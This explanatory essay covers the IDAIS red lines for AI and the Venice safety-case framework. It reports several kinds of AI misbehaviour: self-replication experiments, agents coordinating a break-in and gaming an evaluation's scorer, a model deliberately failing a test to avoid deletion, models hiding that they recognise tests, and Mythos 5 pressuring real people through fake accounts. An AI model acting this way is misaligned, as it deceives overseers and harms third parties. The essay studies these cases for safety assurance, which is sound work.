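# The IDAIS-Venice safety assurance framework and the Beijing red lines

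## What the scientists agreed in Beijing and in Venice

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss the most serious risks of artificial intelligence and sign joint statements about them. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named five red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have. In Venice that September, they proposed a safety assurance framework, under which developers of the most capable models would have to show a national authority that their systems will not cross such lines.

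Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which in 2024 was a project of the American non-profit research group FAR.AI, organises the meetings with different partners each time. Five meetings have taken place so far, near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a news release from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS.

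Most signatories are academics. The best known are Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A few work for companies that build these models. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed in Venice. None of these signatures commits an employer or a government. Diplomats call such meetings Track II. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper on such US-Chinese dialogues from the think tank IAPS, defines the term as "non-governmental, informal, and unofficial contacts" between private people.

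The statements therefore bind no one and can influence policy only through persuasion. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's report on the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In FAR.AI's report on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements in forming policy and regulation. Both reports come from the organisers, who did not name a particular law or rule influenced by the statements.

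### The five red lines

The call for red lines predates the Beijing meeting. In the statement from the 2023 dialogue, printed in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories called for "clear red lines" but did not specify them. If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would have to be shut down immediately. Developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, the signatories said, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training as well.

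The Beijing meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of five red lines, which appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy itself or make itself better "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line extends to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor would cross it just as one that copied its own files would. What counts as meaningful approval remains unclear, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on AI systems that carry out AI research.
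- Power seeking: no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly", and the line depends heavily on that word.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should add "substantially" to anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The danger here is mainly a person with a very helpful machine, and "substantially" implies a comparison with what that person could have done without it.
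- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A criminal who uses an AI tool for one part of an attack seems to fall outside this wording.
- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely, or how able, it is to cross one of the other four lines. Ordinary falsehoods told to users are a different matter. This line protects the checks on the rest, since a test of hacking ability means little if the system can hide that ability from the people running the test.

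The Beijing red lines don't all prohibit the same kind of thing. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, the one on power seeking forbids an action, and the one on weapons mostly concerns an effect on what other people can do. Summaries tend to leave out these differences. In FAR.AI's account of Beijing, for example, the scientists want to prohibit systems that "can" seek power, which is a much wider ban than one on systems that do. Whether a line covers an ability, an action or an effect determines what a tester would have to look for, and how far anyone can test the lines at all is disputed.

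### The burden of proof

Besides setting red lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. They also wanted access to world markets to depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met a shared standard. Most important for what came later, IDAIS declared that the "onus should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, and gave "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as examples of how to do so.

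Those examples differ greatly in strength. An empirical evaluation records what a model does on a set of tasks. A quantitative guarantee would set an upper limit on the probability of some failure. A mathematical proof would rule the failure out altogether, provided its assumptions hold in the real world. The sentence leaves open which of these to use, which models need a demonstration, and when a developer must produce it. The Venice framework is largely an attempt to answer those questions.

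### The framework proposed in Venice

The group met from 6 to 8 September 2024 at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the Venice home of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. According to FAR.AI, the purpose was to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The scientists spent the first half of the event working on a statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. Meaghan Tobin reported in *The New York Times* that the statement came out on 16 September with signatories from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere.

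The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), makes three proposals. Under emergency preparedness agreements, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents and agree in advance on tripwires and contingency plans, and an international body would bring these authorities together. Many governments and philanthropists would fund a programme of independent verification research to develop ways to check safety claims made by developers and perhaps, one day, by other states. The remaining proposal, the safety assurance framework, directly addresses the red lines.

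The safety assurance framework begins by requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, to demonstrate to a domestic authority that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross red lines. The Venice signatories urged states to create national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within their borders.

A developer has to demonstrate more once a model reaches the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which the model may cross a red line or come close to crossing one. A model can reach the threshold before it crosses a line, so the stricter checks can begin in time to help. A model below that level needs "only limited testing and evaluation", which the developer uses to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. The signatories presented this approach as a way to build on and harmonise responsible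 scaling policies, the voluntary documents in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

Above the threshold, testing is no longer enough. Tests give only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model", according to IDAIS, and can warn of a risk but not guarantee safety. This is stricter than the position in Beijing six months earlier, where rigorous evaluations were among the examples of a convincing demonstration. The developer must now submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The signatories borrowed the practice from other fields of safety-critical engineering. They asked that the case carry "high confidence", although two published versions of the statement differ on what the case must show. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also cover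 the company, including its staff's incentives and who is responsible for what.

The framework also includes post-deployment monitoring of approved models, because advanced systems may interact with users and with one another in ways that no laboratory test anticipates. The signatories suggested continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of AI incidents, and reports on where critical systems have come to rely on AI. They also suggested automatic run-time checks, which would verify that the safety case's assumptions about how and where the model will operate still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone runs it outside the intended setting.

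Independent audits would take place throughout the sequence. An outside party would check the developer's claims before deployment, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to verify them. For models above the threshold, states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

A hypothetical case shows how the parts work together. Suppose an authority sets the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks at a model that can get most of the way into a test network but needs a person's help to finish. A model that fails at the early steps goes on sale after routine tests. A more capable model reaches the threshold, so its developer writes a safety case, arguing among other things that only vetted security firms can use the model and that a filter blocks requests to attack live systems. Auditors inspect the access logs and interview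 the engineers who built the filter. A year later, a customer connects the model to a set of software agents that the developer never considered. The safety case assumed there would be no such connection, so when a run-time check detects it, the model shuts down.

The same case shows an ambiguity in the Beijing line, under which no system should be *able* to mount a serious attack autonomously. If the vetted firms' model has that ability and only the filter and the access rules hold it back, it may or may not cross the line, depending on whether "system" means the model alone or the model together with its safeguards. The signatories did not settle that question in either city.

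### Why the developer carries the burden

The signatories want such a demanding arrangement because nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. Bengio said around the time of the Beijing meeting that "science doesn't know how to make sure" that such systems are safe, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). The Venice statement opens with the same admission, that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control and safeguard" such intelligence.

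When it is unclear whether a model is safe, the decision usually depends on who has the burden of proof. The model could be released if a regulator had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's 2023 announcement, Russell said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

The missing science that justifies the burden may also make it impossible to meet, and the rule would then effectively ban the most capable models until research caught up. Russell's remark suggests that he would accept this. The Venice text is milder because its heavy demands fall only on models above the threshold, and the signatories want far more money for research that could help meet those demands. Versions of the text differ on the amount. IDAIS asked for funds that grow to "a significant fraction"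 of global spending on AI research and development, while Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article for the Berggruen-linked magazine *Noema*, printed a text with an eventual target of a third.

### A reference to the red lines, not a fixed list

The Venice framework is only loosely tied to the five Beijing red lines. The duty on developers concerns red lines "such as those defined in" the Beijing statement, and the framework then calls for more scientific consensus on risks and red lines. The Beijing signatories had called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it. A country could therefore adopt the whole Venice procedure with more or fewer than five red lines. The Venice signatories expected national frameworks to vary, and asked states to work towards recognising one another's. That will be harder if countries set different red lines.

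Other lists of red lines have appeared. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement as a similar idea, gives unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction as examples, and likewise does not treat its list as exhaustive. At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the IDAIS signatories again asked developers for safety assurance, and this time also called for global, verifiable red lines. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, notes that earlier statements placed the risks largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some present systems show both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. Propensity means how likely a system is to do something it is able to do.

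The London dialogue of April 2026 was narrower and more concrete. Its statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse. For cyberattacks, the signatories want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds and set them in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This keeps the Venice idea of a trigger and gives it a firmer legal basis. A model that reached the London threshold would be tested and its release delayed, but the signatories did not ask for a safety case.

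## Whether the red lines can be turned into tests

Both the Venice framework and the London proposal assume that someone can tell when a model has reached a threshold. Supporters of red lines think this is possible if scientists agree on a few clear limits, set warning levels well short of them, and measure how close each model has come. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there about the lines, according to the technology news site Silicon UK. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at two research institutes in Beijing, consider clear red lines crucial to preventing AI from threatening humanity's existence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 campaign, asks governments for "clear and verifiable" lines.

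Some doubters find the lines too vague. To test for "unduly" or "substantially", someone must first set a threshold, and that decision is partly political. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's international security centre, Dong favours technical checks but expects the placement of red lines and the choice of which capabilities and propensities to restrain to "remain contentious".

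Others find the lines too narrow, since a model could cross none of the five and still be dangerous. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from a non-profit that helped launch the Global Call, also covers lethal autonomous weapons, human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure, none of which is among the Beijing five. Satisfying both groups of doubters is hard because a longer list of dangers usually adds more vague words like "unduly".

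### What a tester would have to show

The Beijing red lines require different kinds of evidence. One clean success is enough to show that a system can copy itself, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model might succeed with better tools or instructions.

The power-seeking red line forbids a kind of conduct, so a tester has to measure how often a system engages in it, and rare conduct is easy to miss. If a model improperly grabbed power once in every 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses would miss it about 99 times out of 100. At ten million uses a day, the model would still do it about a hundred times daily. The tester would also have to decide which actions count. For example, an agent that asks for a larger computing budget is seeking slightly more power, but probably not unduly.

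The obvious way to test the weapons line is to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Researchers can't let either group build a real weapon, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks and then judge whether the difference between the groups is "substantial". The cyberattack line depends on the harm an attack causes as well as the model's ability to carry it out, so a tester who has seen a model break into a practice network must still estimate how much harm a similar attack would do to a real victim.

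The difference between ability and conduct matters most when a developer adds safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output and restrict access to it. These measures make dangerous conduct less likely, but the ability remains and can resurface if someone gets round them. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, users can try to remove the safeguards. Read literally, the replication line rules out a model that could copy itself but never has, however well its safeguards work. The power-seeking line would allow the same model for as long as it behaved well.

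A ban on ability is therefore the safer rule, but it is very broad. A good programming assistant routinely copies files, starts servers and checks that they run, and a model that can do all of this is close to being able to copy itself. Enforced literally, the red line might forbid many useful products that have never misbehaved.

The Shanghai dialogue of 22 to 25 July 2025, which concentrated on AI deception, took a different approach. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the signatories wanted red lines to focus on how systems behave, considering both "capability and propensity", that is, whether a system can do something and how likely it is to do it. A programming assistant that could copy itself but almost certainly wouldn't might then be acceptable.

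This correction seems sensible, but it makes testing harder. One experiment can show that a system crossed the Beijing replication line, but a propensity is a rate that testers must estimate across many situations. A system that can recognise a test might also behave better during it, which is the problem behind the Beijing deception line.

### Experiments on self-replication

Several groups have run experiments on replication, and they disagree about whether AI systems have crossed the line. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems had crossed it by the end of 2024. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected two open-weight language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to software that let each model type commands on a computer. They told each system to "replicate yourself"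 and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same abilities was running at the end.

The Qwen system succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Llama system in five, and neither refused. In three of the failed trials, the Llama system did not determine what copying itself involved. In another, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault. In a further experiment, the researchers added code that ordered the system to copy itself when a user tried to turn it off, and a copy kept running after the original stopped.

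The trials made it easy for the system to copy itself. Its files were in the folder where it started work, and the main experiments used a machine powerful enough to run two copies. The system did not have to steal anything, pay for anything or get past any defences. It was also acting on an order, so the trials provide no evidence that it would copy itself unprompted.

Even so, the two systems probably crossed the Beijing line as written. The line forbids the ability to copy without "explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers approved the copying by ordering it, but nobody assisted. A system that can do the whole job unaided has the forbidden ability, whether or not anyone asked it to make a copy. Ten trials are too few for a precise success rate, but the line doesn't depend on a rate.

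Pan and colleagues had mostly followed the methods of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest level of replication risk for their own models. Their main change was having the system plan further ahead and reason in smaller steps. The models also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests how much a reassuring result can depend on the tester's effort. By March 2025 the Fudan group had tested 32 systems and counted 11 that could replicate, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

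That spring, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concluded that none of the five leading models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. Its benchmark, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), uses 86 tasks to test four parts of replication: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the developer's control, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. The models succeeded at many components of replication and were improving quickly. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models had more trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

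The British and Fudan results are compatible. The Fudan systems did roughly what the third of the four parts requires, on a machine that already held everything they needed. Black and colleagues were looking for a model that could escape and survive in the world, which is much harder and probably closer to what worried the scientists in Beijing. But the Beijing line does not mention escape or survival. The British researchers also did not need a model to complete the whole sequence, because separate scores for each part are enough to show that a danger is approaching. Their design therefore suits an early-warning threshold better than the red line.

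In 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* described a test in which agents had to break into another machine and leave a working copy of themselves there. A large Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts, depending on the security flaw, and a smaller, newer one reached 33%. The new copies could repeat the process on further machines. These models crossed the Beijing line more clearly than the Fudan systems had, because they had to gain access to the computers they copied themselves onto.

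Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in those experiments, 81%, but it was copying Qwen's weights rather than its own. The Beijing line covers a system that makes exact copies of itself or creates new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Installing a weaker model on someone else's computer doesn't fit either description, so Opus 4.6 may have stayed within the line despite succeeding most often. The signatories are unlikely to have wanted that result, which gives some support to the complaint that the line is too narrow.

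### Anthropic's experiments and their critics

Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices. Such a replicator might take days to double in number, but it would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off. A nine-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware the researchers tried. They also ran a larger model split across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced roughly one word every three or four seconds.

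Their main experiment used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every stage of the copying, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate.

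Critics objected that the experiment was too easy. The imitation devices let the model in without a login, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. Anthropic's researchers described the success rate as an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the tests showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Bonifacic (2026) called the threat "less novel than it seems" in the Engadget article *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

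The missing login matters a great deal for estimating the real danger, but it doesn't affect whether the Beijing line was crossed, because that line has no condition about how well the target is defended. Kurtzer's point about self-replication is more serious. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the copying from a separate server, and what ended up on the devices could not have been a working copy of it. On a strict reading, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in this experiment, though a model that can manage all those steps could quite possibly copy itself on larger machines.

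### The Hugging Face break-in

The cyberattack red line was tested outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a days-long attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

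The attack clearly meets the first half of the Beijing line, since the agents planned and carried it out without a person directing them. It has not been shown to meet the second half, which requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The investigators set out to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not to calculate what the break-in cost Hugging Face. The line also concerns what a system can do, so low losses wouldn't show that the agents fell short of it if they could have done far more damage with a different aim. A regulator who waited for a proven loss would act after the harm the line was meant to prevent.

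The incident also makes it unclear what a tester should test. The Beijing line applies to an "AI system", and 1,200 cooperating agents could be one system or 1,200. A test of a single isolated agent might have missed what the group could do. The evaluation was also a poor guide. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

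### Yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory has made the most direct attempt to turn red lines into a testing scheme. Its paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang et al., 2024) cites both the Beijing and Venice statements and pairs red lines with "yellow lines", its name for early-warning thresholds. As in the Venice statement, a model that crosses a yellow line faces stricter checks.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI built these lines into their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should have its development or release suspended. Testers consider what a model can do, where it will run and who might misuse it. This partly settles whether "system" includes the safeguards around a model, which the Beijing red lines left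 unclear.

The laboratory published its first results that month, covering seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. An update in February 2026 added harder cyberattack scenarios and a replication test with limited resources.

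On self-replication, the July 2025 tests put most models in the green zone and a few reasoning models in the yellow. Seven months earlier, the Fudan group had tested older models and declared the red line crossed. Models had not become less capable in the meantime, so the disagreement must come from how each group defined the line or ran its tests. Yellow lines give regulators an earlier point at which to act, but they don't clarify where the red line is. Two laboratories that disagree about that will probably also disagree about what counts as close to it.

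### What would settle the question

Researchers also disagree about the other half of the replication line, which covers self-improvement. In a March 2026 study, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the researchers were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures that would make companies' work more transparent.

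The replication experiments show that scientists can test for an ability once they have defined it, but not yet that different scientists would choose the same definition. A fair trial would settle in advance whether a model must copy its own weights, whether an order counts as approval, and what defences the target computer should have. Two laboratories, perhaps one in China and one in Britain, could then test the same models separately. If their verdicts matched, supporters would have a strong case that this red line is workable; if not, doubters would have a strong case that it isn't.

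The remaining lines need other kinds of evidence. For cyberattacks, governments would have to set a threshold for losses and agree on how to estimate the damage an interrupted attack could have done. For power seeking, Chinese and Western experts could separately sort the same examples into acceptable and undue, which would show whether they agree on what "unduly" means. Records of how often AI systems cause serious harm in real incidents without crossing any of the five lines could test the complaint that the list is too narrow, which experiments on those lines can't do.

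## Whether a developer can show with high confidence that a model is safe

Once a model reaches an early-warning threshold, the Venice framework requires its developer to submit a high-confidence safety case. The two published versions of the IDAIS statement set different standards for that case. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. The text that Gardels printed in *Noema* requires the developer to show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

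Under the AGORA wording, a developer needs quantitative evidence that convinces scientists in general as well as the regulator. If respected researchers stayed divided, the case would presumably fail. The developer would also have to disclose a good deal, since scientists won't be convinced by evidence they can't see. The *Noema* wording doesn't specify who must be convinced, so an authority could accept a case that many scientists rejected. But it does require an explanation of why the model is safe. A long record of good behaviour from a model that nobody understands might be strong statistical evidence without providing that explanation. The *Noema* wording also allows for some remaining risk, whereas the AGORA wording uses only the word "safe". Neither version gives a figure for how low the risk must be or how confident the developer must be about it.

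Under both versions, the safety case for a sufficiently advanced system should also cover the company itself. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the model, so a reviewer might ask whether bonuses depend on the launch date and who can stop a release. The Venice signatories also suggested that states give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors and lawyers. These factors are hard to quantify, so even the "quantitative" version of a safety case would depend partly on judgements about people.

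### How a safety case is built

Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to show that a system was safe by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how safety cases could work for AI.

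The sample case uses the red lines. Its main claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Each sub-claim is that the model does not cross a particular capability red line. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much the model could improve with better tools. The listed assumptions include a year of expected improvements from better prompts and software, and a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new case.

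A reviewer has to check the logic as well as the evidence. Even if every sub-claim in the sample is true, the main claim follows only if the red lines cover every likely route to a catastrophe. Those who find the Beijing list too narrow would say they do not. Buhl and colleagues offer the sample as an illustration and do not claim it would be good enough for a real system.

The sample relies on an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of four kinds of argument. The other three are that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), that the model reliably refrains from harm it could cause (trustworthiness), and that other AI systems have vouched for the model (deference).

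Inability arguments are the most developed, and evaluators still make them about the strongest models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This bears on the self-improvement half of the Beijing red line on autonomous replication or improvement. But METR said it was uncertain, and its judgment falls well short of high confidence.

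An inability argument also needs a limit that the developer has fixed in advance. A model reaches Anthropic's biology threshold if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. However, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the threshold but wanted to know what score would have counted. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell what result would have made the argument fail.

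Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, leaving developers to rely on arguments that no well-established method can yet support. The outlook for control arguments has worsened since. Control depends partly on monitors that catch a misbehaving model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, including Buhl, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

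### What clean tests can show

The Venice signatories called the picture from testing coarse-grained, and a hypothetical example based on the replication red line shows one reason why. Suppose a developer argues that its model could copy itself but won't do so without approval. Testers put the model in *n* realistic situations where it could make a copy, and it never does. If its true rate of copying is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*.

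So 300 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. The target in Buhl and colleagues' sample is a risk below one in ten million per year. To support that from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe.

Engineers in other fields arrive at very low failure rates by combining higher ones. If a model tries to copy itself in 1% of situations and a filter misses 1% of attempts, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, provided that the two failures are independent. The failures may well be linked, because a model sophisticated enough to plan an escape could also be better at getting past the filter. Developers have no agreed scientific way to determine how closely such failures are linked. In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Barez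 were still calling for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

The 3/*n* limit also holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Thirty thousand versions of the same prompt aren't 30,000 independent trials. If the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the trials aren't representative, and running more of them won't fix that.

### Models that recognise tests

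Unlike aircraft parts, some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025) of the evaluation group Apollo Research, described experiments in which researchers directly altered a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed this awareness and less common when they added it.

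Models now often recognize when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. When the institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report from December, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 96% figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 80% for Opus 4.6, since a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is.

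The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test made Mythos 5.2 behave better. In the worst case, a model would suspect a test in 96% of trials and never copy itself in those trials. Only 12 of 300 clean trials would then provide information about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the upper limit on its rate of copying in that state would be about 22% rather than 1%.

If a model crosses the Beijing red line on deception, the evidence that it hasn't crossed the other four is also in doubt, and more tests of the same kind can't remove that doubt. If a reviewer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model is misleading its testers, and a deceptive model is as likely to pass the next test as an honest one, a pass should leave that estimate at one in ten.

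There is some evidence of such deception. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers on a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. One such episode does not cross the red line, which requires a model to be able to mislead people consistently. But it shows that a test can understate a model's abilities, and inability arguments depend on tests not doing so.

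Awareness of testing can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. For instance, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

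The investigators concluded that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real targets for fake ones can do just as much damage as one that doesn't. It also means that bad behaviour in a test counts heavily against a model, while good behaviour counts only a little in its favour.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved the models or because they were more aware of being in a test. A developer needs to answer that question to argue that a model is trustworthy.

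### The rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated its risk from misalignment (the model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low". Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" for earlier models but changed the rating in August because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

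Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which is much like a safety case, gives the reasoning behind the lower confidence. It makes eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and combines different kinds of argument. It begins with the deception problem, claiming that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers. It then argues that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it did, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a review by the kind of system under suspicion can't carry much weight by itself.

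Words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" do not provide the quantitative analysis described in the AGORA wording. The report comes closer to the *Noema* wording, since a reader can follow the steps and see which ones are weak. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than it believes.

Critics have focused on that weakness. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card describes an audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, an omission cheema (2026) criticised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. That estimate matters more than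 the 96% figure because it would show how much to discount a test the model passes.

Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low. He also wrote that judgements about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. An experienced judgement may be right, but it isn't the demonstration the Venice signatories had in mind, so Anthropic's rating is best read as an informed opinion with stated reasons.

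### Whether companies would finish a safety case in time

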